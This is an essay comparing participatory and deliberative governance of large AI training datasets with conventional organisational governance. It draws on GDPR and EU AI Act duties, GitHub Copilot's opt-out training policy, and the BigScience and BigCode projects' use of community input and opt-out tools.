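# Participatory and Deliberative Governance of Large AI Data Projects Compared with Conventional Data Governance

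## What large AI data projects decide, and what taking part means

A large AI data project assembles and uses data on very many people or works to train or evaluate AI models. The data may be web pages, photographs, program code, speech or medical records. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited one public example, DataComp CommonPool, which holds 12.8 billion image-caption pairs from the web. By then, users had downloaded it and its smaller subsets about 2.2 million times.

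Someone has to decide what goes into a large AI dataset and what happens to it afterwards. *Participatory data stewardship* (2021), a report from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, describes data governance as the framework that defines who has authority over data and what they may do with it. In most projects, that authority stays with the organisation running the project. The people who wrote the text, appear in the photographs or will live with the resulting system seldom have any. People have long disagreed about whether these groups should have authority, which of them should have it, and how much.

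### From sourcing to removal

Suppose a company is choosing where to get web text to train a general-purpose language model, which people will ask about their health among much else. Most developers use a web crawl that overlaps at least partly with Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation's archive of the web, according to the review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). A crawl is cheap and broad, and the company doesn't have to negotiate with anyone. Rights holders (those with legal rights in the material, such as copyright) lose the chance to bargain. An active minority of users writes most of the web, and that minority leans towards rich, educated, Western populations, so a model trained on a crawl will probably serve other people less well. The date of the crawl also matters. CommonPool's curators used snapshots from 2014 to 2022, before many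 site owners began telling AI crawlers to stay away, and those later objections did not affect pages the archive already held.

A raw crawl contains spam and abuse, so the company filters it and has to decide what counts as good or harmful text. Quality filters trained on Wikipedia and similar pages tend to favour writing from wealthy, educated, urban areas. To filter out abuse, developers often use a classifier to score each document's toxicity, then remove documents that score above a chosen cut-off. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) notes that the documentation of one widely used classifier recommends cut-offs from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the developer's goals. A lower cut-off benefits future users if the model produces less abuse as a result, but it disadvantages people whose ordinary writing resembles what the filter looks for.

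Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models, tested the filtering methods they found, and concluded that filters meant to remove harmful content also reduce the presence of vulnerable groups in the data. In a follow-up audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four filters over sentences from Common Crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a list of sexual vocabulary caught 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of slurs caught a slightly larger share of the sentences mentioning cisgender people. Two annotators then read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. This figure may not generalize, because both annotators were linguistics students and the researchers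 had deliberately over-sampled sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, but it does show that human readers can judge text very differently from the filters developers rely on.

The company must also decide which personal details to remove. Usernames, passwords and email addresses are obvious choices, but The Turing Way's *Data Governance for the Machine Learning Pipeline*, a chapter of an online handbook for researchers, points out that people from a particular country, or with a particular disability, may know of other details that would expose them. Automated cleaning also misses a lot. Hong and colleagues estimate that CommonPool contains at least 136,000 images of résumés, and that its face-blurring tool missed at least 100 million images of real faces. A less careful search saves the project money but leaves the risk with the data subjects, the people whom the data is about.

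Annotators then label the text, usually with categories that someone else has written. *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse* (2026) argues that such categories carry political assumptions, and that the communities concerned should help define them and check the borderline cases. The same applies to health categories. If there is a label for dangerous medical advice, someone must decide whether it covers a patient's account of stopping chemotherapy. A broad label protects readers who might copy the patient, but it also removes an experience that other patients may want to hear about.

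Then the company writes the documentation, often a datasheet, which records what the dataset contains and why and how the company built it. CommonPool's curators stated in their datasheet that sensitive data was "highly likely" to be present. Such disclosures help developers decide whether to use the data. They help data subjects much less, since few will read a datasheet. A full list of sources would at least let rights holders find their own work.

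Access terms set who may use a dataset and for what. CommonPool's curators intended it for academic research but released it under a licence that permits commercial use. By contrast, participants in *Terms of Care* (2026), a study of disability communities that hold their own datasets, adapted standard Creative Commons licence clauses to restrict use in particular sectors and require respectful representation. They were acting as data stewards, the people or bodies responsible for looking after data and deciding on its use for an employer or a community. They still worried about how anyone would monitor or enforce the terms.

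CommonPool was released as a table of web addresses, from which each user downloads the images, with face-blurring that the user can switch off. This form of release spares the curators from hosting the images, and it makes it hard to determine who is responsible for them. When someone found their own medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier dataset of the same design, one of the dataset's creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

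That person was asking for removal, the last decision in the sequence, when having a say is worth much less than at the start. Under opt-in, a project uses data only if the person agrees; under opt-out, it uses the data unless the person objects. Opt-out is far easier for the project, but data subjects must discover that they are in the dataset and then work to get out. The Turing Way explains that even a successful request normally affects only future versions. Removing personal information from an already trained model is an unsolved technical problem.

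### The same choice, made in different ways

The company has to decide whether its dataset should include forum posts about illness. *Ethical and Information Governance Considerations for Promoting Digital Social Interventions* describes patients' posts as a rich source of information on what patients need and worry about, and a model trained on them might give better answers to people who have just been diagnosed. But the posts are also intimate, and patients wrote them for one another.

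Under conventional data governance, the organisation's own staff and committees decide, within the law, and at most inform outsiders. They would check that the forum's pages are public, read its terms of use, remove names and go ahead. Internal oversight, meaning review by legal, privacy or ethics teams that the organisation appoints, might add conditions. *Catch the Patient, Not the AI* (2026), a study of a lymphoma forum, took a similar approach. Anyone could read the threads without logging in, the terms of use allowed research, and Chinese ethics rules exempt research on public, de-identified data, so the study went ahead without further consent or any contact with members. It was academic research, not AI training, but a company's lawyers could reason similarly.

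The objection is that this procedure establishes what is allowed without finding out what members would accept. *Evaluating Peer Online Forums to Support Health* argues that consent through terms and conditions is not valid where people must agree in order to use the forum. Knowing that their posts are public also does not mean that people agree to every reuse. The studies summarised in *Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care* suggest that forum users consider commercial reuse inappropriate and are more willing to accept reuse for the public good. If so, checking whether a page is public will not show whether members would accept the reuse, because that depends on what the company wants the posts for.

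Participatory governance lets people outside the project team influence specific decisions about data or design. The company might ask the forum's members whether to include their posts, let them exclude certain threads, or give their moderators a seat on the committee that decides. In a deliberative process, participants learn about an issue, hear arguments and discuss it before giving a judgement. The company could bring together forty people, have them question an oncologist, a privacy lawyer and some forum members over two weekends, and ask for a recommendation. An online poll of members would be participatory but not deliberative. A long discussion within the company's ethics committee may be thoughtful, but it isn't participatory because outsiders have no part in it.

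It is not obvious whom to invite, because an affected community can be either the people whose data the project uses or the people who will bear the consequences of the resulting system, and these groups can differ. Forum members run the privacy risk, while much of the benefit may go to people who have not yet fallen ill. The Ada Lovelace Institute uses the term "beneficiaries" to cover both data subjects and anyone else whom the use of the data might affect.

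### Contributing, being consulted, deciding

Forum members contribute to the dataset when the company copies their posts, and annotators contribute by labelling them, but neither group gains any say over the project by doing so. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) argues that developers frequently treat affected communities as sources of data when those communities should have authority over how systems are trained and evaluated. Consultation falls between contributing and deciding, since the organisation asks for advice but may ignore it. When participants have binding authority, the organisation may not proceed against their decision.

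The best-known scale of participation is Arnstein's (1969) *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, which drew on US federal anti-poverty and urban renewal programmes to set out eight rungs. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, are substitutes for participation. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, let people hear, speak or advise, but officials keep the right to decide. The top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, give citizens a growing share of the decision. The Ada Lovelace Institute has since adapted the ladder to data, with five levels from informing people to empowering them, for instance by letting them set licensing terms or vote on a governing board. *The Right to AI* (2025), a position paper, places users of most AI systems no higher than informing or consultation.

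Arnstein called the ladder a simplification and warned that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc. One of her cases shows that participation on a low rung can change a decision. Planners in Denver assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. Residents explained that those shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed cheques, and the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead of classes. The residents influenced the plan without having authority over it. In data projects, advice may likewise change a filter or a label even if nobody has to follow it.

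Fung (2006), in *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance*, objects that the ladder mixes a measure of influence with a judgement that more influence is better, although consultation is sometimes the more suitable role. Fung, a political scientist, asks who takes part, how they communicate and decide, and what authority they have. Selection ranges from admitting anyone who turns up, which tends to favour the wealthier and better educated, through random selection to using paid representatives of organised interests. Participants may only listen, or they may state preferences, bargain, or reason together towards agreement. Their authority ranges from none, beyond educating themselves, to direct control. A mini-public, a small group chosen to resemble the wider population and deliberate on its behalf, scores well on representativeness and discussion but may have no authority. (Fung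 also applies the term to open meetings and stakeholder bodies.) A patients' association with a veto over the forum posts would have strong authority but perhaps an unrepresentative membership.

### Where participation has occurred

The broadest recent inventory is the atlas of 131 participatory AI projects in *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026). It combines 95 projects from an earlier systematic review with further cases from audited searches. Each project had to develop, deploy or maintain an AI system, and public documents had to describe a way for affected people, their representatives or frontline practitioners to influence decisions. Mushkani excluded projects whose only evidence of participation was passive data collection or a press release. Each project could count towards several stages of development.

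| Stage at which participation occurred | Projects | Share of 131 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem formulation | 85 | 65% |
| Governance | 72 | 55% |
| Evaluation | 57 | 44% |
| Data collection | 37 | 28% |
| Deployment | 33 | 25% |
| Design | 24 | 18% |
| Model training | 16 | 12% |
| Model development | 9 | 7% |

Outsiders therefore take part mostly when a project sets its aims or reviews its results, and much less often when the model is built. The 37 projects under data collection come closest to the decisions described above, but that figure probably overstates outsiders' influence over data, because it can include projects where volunteers gathered or labelled material but had a say only in other parts of the project. Mushkani coded 39 projects as community-led and only 3 as co-governance. Taken at face value, those labels suggest that communities with real power have mostly gained it by running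 projects themselves, and very seldom by sharing control of someone else's.

The atlas cannot show what share of AI projects involve outsiders, because it includes only projects with some participation. It emphasises public, civic and humanitarian work, so it largely omits commercial training datasets. Mushkani searched mainly English- and German-language sources, which helps to explain why half the records come from North America and Europe, and says that the collection is not a census. The evidence is also uneven, because 24 of the 131 entries are still candidates for review. The shortage of model-building cases could partly reflect what organisations choose to publish, though it would take a great many undocumented cases to reverse the pattern.

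People disagree about who should have a say in large AI data projects. Some would leave data decisions to the organisation running the project, because it has the expertise and is accountable for the result. Others would open the work to individual contributors and let people withdraw their own data, as the BigScience and BigCode collaborations tried to do. Some would give a say to mini-publics. Others would give it to the communities the data comes from, and they include advocates of Indigenous data sovereignty, the claim that Indigenous peoples have collective authority over data about them, their languages and their lands. Critics of all these schemes warn of participation-washing, the use of apparent participation to legitimise decisions that participants could not change. Much of the dispute is about whether outside involvement produces different data and models, whether projects that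 leave people out lose trust and therefore data, and whether any of these arrangements can work at the scale and speed of an AI project and at a cost its organisers will accept.

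## The case for keeping data decisions inside the organisation

The first argument for leaving data decisions to the organisation running the project is liability. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, whoever determines why and how to process personal data is the "controller", and answers to regulators and courts for the result. A regulator cannot fine a panel of citizens for approving a bad dataset, so if the panel's decision bound the organisation, the organisation would be liable for mistakes it had no power to prevent, and each could blame the other. This counts against giving outsiders binding authority, but hardly against consulting them.

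Data decisions also benefit from technical expertise. To learn how a stricter toxicity filter affects a language model, someone has to train models on differently filtered data and compare them. The project team can do this and quickly revise the filter if the results are poor. It can also treat similar cases alike, whereas two panels might reach opposite conclusions about two almost identical patient forums.

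Some of the material has to stay confidential. Letting outsiders inspect medical records would expose patients' information further, and publicly debating the exact rules that catch malicious web pages would help the people who write those pages. The law sometimes requires confidentiality. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the EU's AI Act so that more developers may use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, to look for bias in their systems. One condition is that no other party receives or has access to that data. But confidentiality is a weaker reason for keeping outsiders out of the decisions than for keeping them away from the data, because people can discuss whether to use patients' records, or which groups to test for bias, without seeing any records.

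The last argument is that elected legislatures have already set limits on the use of data, and that they have a better claim to speak for the public than forty people chosen by lot or whichever association takes part. The Omnibus passed through the European Parliament and the Council after the EU's data protection authorities and two advisory committees had given opinions. Further participation inside each company might add nothing, or might let a well-organised group win what it had failed to win in parliament. Fung's point that open meetings attract wealthier and better-educated people supports this worry.

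Legislation leaves many data decisions to companies, such as whether to copy posts from a patient forum. Defenders of internal decision-making can answer that legislatures leave most business decisions open on purpose, and that nobody expects the public to vote on which stories a newspaper prints. The newspaper comparison is weaker for training data, because the people in a dataset often have no dealings with the company and so cannot take their business elsewhere.

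### From legal basis to audit

Suppose again that a company wants to train a language model on forum posts about illness. In a well-run organisation, the dataset first gets an owner, a senior manager who is accountable for it and decides who may use it. "Owner" is a job title here, and the patients may still hold the copyright in what they wrote. A data steward, in this case an employee, keeps track of where the posts came from, what the fields mean and how good the data is. A custodian, usually in the IT or security team, stores the data and enforces the access rights the owner sets. Titles vary between companies, but separating these roles stops an engineer who wants the data from granting themselves access.

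Lawyers then establish a legal basis. The GDPR offers six, including consent, but a company can't easily ask millions of strangers for consent, so developers who scrape the web tend to rely on "legitimate interests". The company itself has to identify an interest, show that it needs the data to pursue it, and check that the rights and interests of the data subjects do not override it. Health data also needs a separate exception, because the GDPR prohibits most uses of it. One exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public", though lawyers could disagree about whether this includes a post under a pseudonym on an open forum.

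Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before the start of any project that is likely to create a high risk for people, such as one that uses health data on a large scale. The assessment must describe the processing and its purposes, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to data subjects, and set out measures to address them. If the organisation has a data protection officer, it must seek that officer's advice. If a high risk would remain despite the measures, it must consult the regulator before going ahead. It does not have to publish the assessment.

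This procedure involves people outside the organisation mainly through Article 35(9), which requires the controller to seek the views of data subjects or their representatives "where appropriate", without prejudice to commercial or public interests or to security. The company could survey forum members or talk to a patients' association, but it decides whether doing so is appropriate. European data protection regulators tightened this a little in 2017 with guidance that an organisation should record why it did not seek views, or why it went against those it received. They accept as reasons for not asking that it would reveal business plans or be disproportionate or impracticable. A company with an unreleased product will often be able to give one of these reasons, so it must consider consulting forum members but can often avoid doing so. If the assessment stays private, they will never read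 the reason.

Once the dataset exists, a data access committee may rule on requests to use it, as is common in medical research. An applicant explains what they want the data for, which parts they need and who will handle it. The committee checks the request against the terms on which the organisation obtained the data. It may grant only part of the request or require the applicant to work inside a secure system. The organisation appoints the members, who are typically staff and specialists. Some committees include patients, which makes the arrangement more participatory.

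Engineers filter and label the posts, and the steward records which version of each filter they used, so that someone can later work out why a given post is in the data. Finally, internal auditors check whether the team did what it promised. They might search a sample for names the filter should have removed, or compare access logs with the committee's approvals. They should report to senior management, not to the project's own managers. Because these auditors look for departures from policy, they would approve a dataset that forum members hated if the team had followed the rules.

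### What the EU AI Act adds

Article 10 of the AI Act regulates the data used to develop high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. The training, validation and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. Developers must account for where the data came from, how they labelled and cleaned it, and what they assume it measures. They must also look for gaps in the data and for biases that could harm people or lead to discrimination. The article does not require them to consult the people concerned.

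These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them. According to its recitals, this was because late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline, according to the law firm Cooley. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to another law firm, Lewis Silkin (2026).

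Developers of general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots, have a different duty, which is already in force. Article 53(1)(d) requires them to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the required form a "common minimal baseline". Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) that the form covers the developer and model, the sources (public and private datasets, scraped pages, user data and synthetic data), and how the developer respected copyright reservations and removed illegal content. The summary is meant to help people with a legitimate interest, such as rights holders, enforce their rights.

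| Duty | Covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality and bias checks (Article 10) | Stand-alone high-risk systems | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| Data quality and bias checks (Article 10) | High-risk systems in regulated products | Applies from 2 August 2028 |
| Public training-content summary (Article 53) | General-purpose models released since 2 August 2025 | In force, and enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
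| Public training-content summary (Article 53) | Older general-purpose models | Due by 2 August 2027 |

The Commission can now fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A summary published with a finished model comes too late to influence what went into it, so it counts as informing on Arnstein's ladder. It is also harder to argue that legislatures have already set the limits for high-risk systems while the limits specific to their training data are still a year or more away, though the GDPR and discrimination law apply in the meantime.

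### GitHub Copilot's interaction data

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, sells an AI coding assistant called Copilot. Until 2026 it said it would not train on data from any Copilot plan, according to Classmethod's *I checked the settings* (2026). On 25 March it announced that from 24 April it would train on "interaction data" from the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless users opted out. Interaction data includes what people type to Copilot, the suggestions they accept or edit, the code around their cursor, their comments and file names, and how they move around a project.

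GitHub made this decision itself, and its chief product officer, Mario Rodriguez, announced it. Neither of the two announcements mentions asking users first or carrying out an impact assessment. GitHub may still have done an assessment, since companies need not publish them. For users in the UK and the European Economic Area, GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) names legitimate interests as the legal basis. Under the new terms, every user on these plans who doesn't opt out also grants GitHub and its affiliates, including Microsoft, a licence to train on this material.

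GitHub gave users a month's notice and let them opt out by switching off one setting. Those who had already refused to let GitHub collect this data for product improvement stayed out automatically, and nobody lost features by opting out. GitHub promised to stop collecting data from the moment a user opted out, but did not promise to remove what a model had learned from earlier data. Users can separately ask for deletion of their data or object to its use. The curators of The Stack, a public dataset of source code, also relied on opt-out, but programmers could ask to have their code removed from the dataset.

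GitHub justified the change mainly by the results of training on interaction data from Microsoft employees. It reported "meaningful improvements", including higher acceptance rates in several programming languages, but gave no figures. An acceptance rate is a useful measure of how often programmers keep a suggestion, but it doesn't establish that the code is more secure, which was another benefit GitHub said users' data would bring. GitHub also said that its approach matched established industry practice. That seems accurate, since James (2026), in *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*, lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Meta's AI tools among those that collect conversations and let users opt out. But a practice can be common even if users haven't agreed to it, especially when they are included by default.

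GitHub handled this fairly carefully by the standards of conventional governance. It listed what it would collect, promised filters for sensitive data, and ruled out giving the data to other AI developers for their own training. It also explained the awkward distinction that it would not train on stored private code but could train on the parts Copilot processes while someone works on that code.

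Some outsiders did, however, constrain GitHub's decision by contract. GitHub exempted customers on the Business and Enterprise plans, citing the data protection agreements that govern their accounts. ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy* adds that students and teachers were exempt too. Individual subscribers, who seldom negotiate terms with GitHub, were given a default that they could change in their settings.

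The training setting is also controlled by the person using Copilot, who may not own the code. Washington State University responded with its *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy*, which bars personal Copilot plans from university code unless the user has switched training off and obtained written approval. A university has an IT department to write such rules and staff who must follow them, but a programmer who shares a private project with a few volunteers can only ask them to change their settings.

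Early reactions were hostile. HotHardware's *GitHub Reverses Course And Will Train AI On Your Copilot Data* counted 172 downvotes and 66 mostly negative comments on GitHub's discussion thread. People who are annoyed are more likely to comment, so these numbers are weak evidence of what Copilot users in general think. GitHub could have surveyed a representative sample before it decided, but if it did, it did not mention the results.

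### What insiders can miss, and whether research can supply it

A company's reviewers can misjudge how people will react to a lawful use of data. NHS England paused work on Foresight, a model trained on patient records, after doctors' representatives objected that nobody had consulted them. Reviewers may also miss a harm that is obvious to the people it affects, such as when a list of banned words removes ordinary writing about transgender people from a dataset.

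Defenders of internal decisions reply that a company can learn all this without sharing authority. It can survey users, interview forum members at length and pay a specialist in disability or medical ethics to criticise its plans. This is a good reply where public attitudes are concerned, because a properly sampled survey reaches people who would never attend a meeting and probably represents users better than a committee of volunteers would. A survey is less good at finding unfamiliar harms, because it covers only the questions someone thought to ask. Long interviews and outside advisers help with that, if the company chooses people who know the community and gives them enough time.

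Research does much less about conflicts of interest. When GitHub weighs its interest in better models against its users' privacy, its own employees make the decision. The GDPR offers some protection, since an organisation may not dismiss or penalise its data protection officer for doing the job, and the officer reports to the highest level of management. But the officer only advises. If a survey found that most users objected, the company's managers would still decide whether to publish the result and whether to act on it. A company could commit in advance to publishing the findings and explaining any departure from them, which would put it under some pressure while leaving the decision in its hands. If outsiders are wanted only because the company lacks information, good research may supply it, but more research won't help much if the worry is that the company will use the information in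 its own favour.

### How well has internal review worked?

It is hard to tell how well internal governance works, because organisations seldom publish their impact assessments or audit reports, and outsiders do not hear about datasets that a company's lawyers stopped. The known cases are therefore skewed towards failures. In one of them, CommonPool, the curators recognised the risk of sensitive data but did too little about it. Outside auditors could discover this only because the dataset was public. A company that keeps its training data private may have done better or worse, but outsiders have no comparable way to check.

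The training-content summaries allow a more systematic comparison, although it measures disclosure and not the quality of the data. In January 2026, five months after the duty to publish them began, Blankvoort and colleagues looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. They found four from smaller developers, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model that was not presented as the official summary. One evaluator scored each document against up to 242 checks, and another verified the scores. The summary for Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document scored 33% and 25%. Its response to the question of whether the developer had used public data was that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

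Five documents are a small sample, and some developers had an easier task than others. Bria AI, which also scored well, reported using only licensed data, about which the form requires little. But the Apertus result shows that a developer can fill in the form properly, so the absence of any summary from the six large companies is hard to blame on the form alone. Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv that they were still working out what the rules required. They also could not be penalised until August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August. The poor start suggests that a legal duty does not achieve much until someone enforces it, but if fuller summaries follow, defenders of internal decisions will have some evidence that a regulator can discipline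 companies without the public taking part.

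## The case for open collaboration and individual opt-out

Supporters of open collaboration want outsiders involved long before a developer publishes a summary of its training data. They argue that a data project is better governed when it works in public, lets outsiders join its decision-making groups, and gives every contributor a way to see and withdraw their material.

One argument for open collaboration is that outsiders catch mistakes and know things the team does not. Someone who reads Swahili every day can say which websites carry decent Swahili, and a lawyer who specialises in software licences may notice that the team has misread one. Another argument is that people can withdraw their work from a dataset only if they can check whether it is there. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, point out that creators cannot check this when developers keep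 their training data secret. Individual opt-out also avoids the difficulty of choosing representatives, since each person decides only about their own material.

Two projects have tried this on a large scale. BigScience built a multilingual text dataset called ROOTS in 2021 and 2022, and its successor, BigCode, built The Stack. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, helped lead both.

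### The structure BigScience proposed

BigScience was a volunteer research collaboration that trained BLOOM, a multilingual language model, on a French public supercomputer. *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), a case study by the project's organisers, describes 30 working groups on subjects ranging from model design to data sourcing and law. Participants could join several groups and start new ones. The groups aimed for consensus, so before moving on they tried to address the concerns of anyone affected by a decision or with relevant expertise.

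*Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) proposed an international Data Stewardship Organization to govern language data in the long term, with several parties sharing control of a collection. Data providers, such as a newspaper or a library, would decide whether to share their material and for what uses. Data hosts would store it and grant access on the terms agreed with the provider. Data modellers, who train the models, could choose among the available sources but would have to accept those terms. Rights holders and data subjects could contest the inclusion of their material. The organisation would bring the parties together to agree on common rules and tools.

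If a patient forum joined such a scheme, its operator would be the provider. The operator could offer the threads for medical research but refuse commercial use, and the host would then have to turn away a company that wanted them for a chatbot. GitHub's individual users never had such binding authority over Copilot's training data. But only the forum's operator would hold this authority, so forum members would still depend on the operator to consult them.

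The group based its proposal on values it found in BigScience's working documents, including a right of individuals and communities to control whether public resources include their language data. Participants with ties to Africa and South-East Asia warned that fully open data could be exploitative, and wanted the benefits shared fairly. Some communities have since written their own licences to prevent such exploitation. Jernite and colleagues also conceded that the participants represented only a small portion of the world's cultures, and that rules based on their values alone might favour their interests.

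BigScience did not manage to set up the organisation before it trained BLOOM, but it did adopt some of the practices. It asked certain providers, including the French newspaper *Le Monde*, for explicit permission, kept sources separate until late in the processing so that it could trace each one, and released different parts of the dataset on different terms. The providers it asked could therefore refuse, but everyone else had no standing body to turn to.

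### How speakers chose the text in ROOTS

ROOTS contains 1.6 TB of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. According to BigScience's papers on ROOTS and BLOOM, the organisers started with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages and recruited fluent speakers. On the advice of language communities, they expanded Swahili to the Niger-Congo family, and Hindi and Urdu to a larger group of Indic languages. After that, any three participants fluent in another language could add it if they committed to selecting sources and guiding the processing.

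Speakers then catalogued sources at hackathons, which BigScience ran with groups such as Masakhane, a network of researchers on African languages. For each source they recorded details such as its languages and licence, who held it and whether it was likely to contain personal information. Akiki and colleagues add that participants could list anything useful for their own work, even if unsuitable for BLOOM, because the organisers wanted the catalogue to benefit the people who compiled it.

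The final catalogue had 252 sources. Sources that participants had selected and documented made up about 62% of ROOTS by size. The other 38% came from OSCAR, a multilingual collection drawn from Common Crawl, but fluent speakers set the quality-filter cut-offs for this text in their own languages. Participants therefore helped choose the languages, sources and filter settings, decisions that most developers leave to engineers.

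The participants did not speak for everyone in the data. When they nominated a website, the team could extract its pages from Common Crawl without contacting the people who wrote them. A fluent speaker can judge whether a news site is well written, but that does not give them any particular standing to consent on behalf of its journalists.

### Where BigScience's participation fell short

More than 1,200 people registered for BigScience, but Akiki and colleagues could trace direct contributions to the released work for only 365 of them, about 30%. Others may have helped in ways that left no trace, for example by objecting to a bad idea in a meeting. Contributors whose location was known to the organisers lived in 38 countries, and the largest group was in the United States.

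The timetable caused a more serious problem. Ideally, the team would have settled how to govern the data before looking for sources, and revised the rules after analysing what it had collected. But its time on the supercomputer was limited, so the groups had to do much of this work in parallel, with some people collecting data while others were still working out who should control it.

Reaching consensus was also slow. When it threatened a deadline, Hugging Face often assigned its own staff to resolve the problem, and Akiki and colleagues doubt that BigScience would have achieved as much without them. This lends some support to keeping decisions inside the organisation, since someone has to be able to complete the work. It also suggests that the company had the most influence when decisions were most urgent.

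The ethical charter shows how a process can widen participation while limiting deliberation. Few people engaged with the charter until a first draft existed. The organisers then adopted the final version through a questionnaire, which reached participants who had no time for long discussions of ethics but gave them less room to debate individual points.

BigScience was not a legal entity, which made it easy for volunteers to join without much oversight from their employers. It also meant that the project could not buy licences for texts or pay volunteers, so people who could not afford to work unpaid were probably less likely to take part. In a closing survey, respondents complained of poor communication between groups, the dominance of English and the difficulty of joining late. Almost 70% said they would join a follow-up project, but only 24 people answered the survey, and they may well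 have been the most enthusiastic.

### BigCode's working groups and licence filter

BigCode started in September 2022 with a narrower aim, to build a public dataset of computer code and train models on it. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) describes how it is run. A steering committee, led by Harm de Vries of the software company ServiceNow and Leandro von Werra of Hugging Face, manages research strategy and breaks ties when a working group can't agree. Participants may join any working group, or start one if the committee approves. In May 2023 BigCode had 675 participants across 62 countries, including 222 in the United States.

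Applicants to BigCode needed a professional research background and time to commit, so a hobbyist whose code was in the dataset could not simply join the group deciding what to do with it. ServiceNow had also spent several months collecting code from GitHub before BigCode launched. On Arnstein's ladder, BigCode looks like partnership for the researchers who joined, within limits set by two companies, and closer to informing for most programmers.

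BigCode tried to infer those programmers' wishes from their licences. A permissive licence, such as the MIT licence, allows almost any reuse, usually on condition that copies keep the copyright notice. A copyleft licence also requires anyone who distributes a modified version to use the same terms. The first version of The Stack was meant to contain only permissively licensed code. According to ServiceNow's *BigCode collaboration introduces The Stack*, the licence detector found no licence for about 81% of repositories (the folders where GitHub users keep their projects), and BigCode left those out.

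Openness helped correct this filter. *The Stack* (2022), the paper that introduced the dataset, wrongly counted three kinds of weak copyleft licence as permissive. After someone pointed this out, BigCode removed the affected files, and specialists in legal technology helped it compile a better list of 193 permissive licences.

Hughes and colleagues explain that BigCode wanted only licences without an attribution clause, because a model cannot reliably credit the code it learned from. Yet the original list included the MIT licence, which requires the copyright notice to accompany copies and substantial portions of the software. BigCode built a search tool that lets users check whether a model's output matches code in the dataset, but leaves it to them to credit the author.

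### How a programmer gets code removed

Many programmers chose their licences before code-writing models existed, so BigCode added an opt-out. In November 2022 it launched "Am I in The Stack", a website where programmers can enter a GitHub username to see which of that user's repositories are in the dataset. The site generates a link to a GitHub request to remove some or all of those repositories, and a logged-in user can send the request in two clicks.

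BigCode then checks that the person asking owns the repository. It followed GitHub's rule that the owner controls a repository, so it could verify requests automatically by comparing usernames. It stores approved requests to keep the code out of future versions of The Stack. According to BigCode's *Datasets*, it removes the code from the next version and planned to release a new version every three months. Anyone who downloads The Stack must agree to switch to the latest permitted version.

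BigCode's opt-out process gives the programmer a much better option than the person who found their medical records in LAION-5B had. The programmer can search the dataset without downloading terabytes of code, and does not have to persuade a separate web host to act. But it is still an opt-out, so BigCode includes the code first and the programmer must ask to have it removed.

### From permissive code to unlicensed code

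The second version of The Stack, which BigCode released in 2024, drew on Software Heritage, a nonprofit archive of source code. The dataset included unlicensed files as well as permissively licensed ones. Lozhkov and colleagues excluded copyleft code, partly because they were unsure how the copyleft community felt about AI training and partly because there was relatively little such code.

This gave the opt-out a larger role. Programmers who attach an MIT licence have at least said that others may reuse their work, even if they were not thinking of AI. Publishing code without a licence gives no such permission, and copyright normally reserves reuse to the author. In the first version, the licence filter therefore provided some consent before anyone had to opt out. In the second, owners of unlicensed code could influence its use only by objecting afterwards.

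BigCode's community still helped to clean the data. Fifteen volunteers inspected samples from about 1,000 file types and excluded 130 of them, which removed 39 programming languages from the dataset. The team used the social network X to announce its next training run, updated the search tool, and gave programmers until 20 November 2023 to opt out. It applied these requests to source code and to discussions on GitHub, but not to several other sources it used for training, including software documentation and posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

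Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* followed in July 2026. The full version covers 224 million GitHub repositories, again with both permissively licensed and unlicensed files. Hugging Face collected the code directly from GitHub, finishing in August 2025. It also made a smaller training version, using software to remove many names, passwords and email addresses. The full version still contains these details, and anyone who builds a dataset from it is responsible for removing them.

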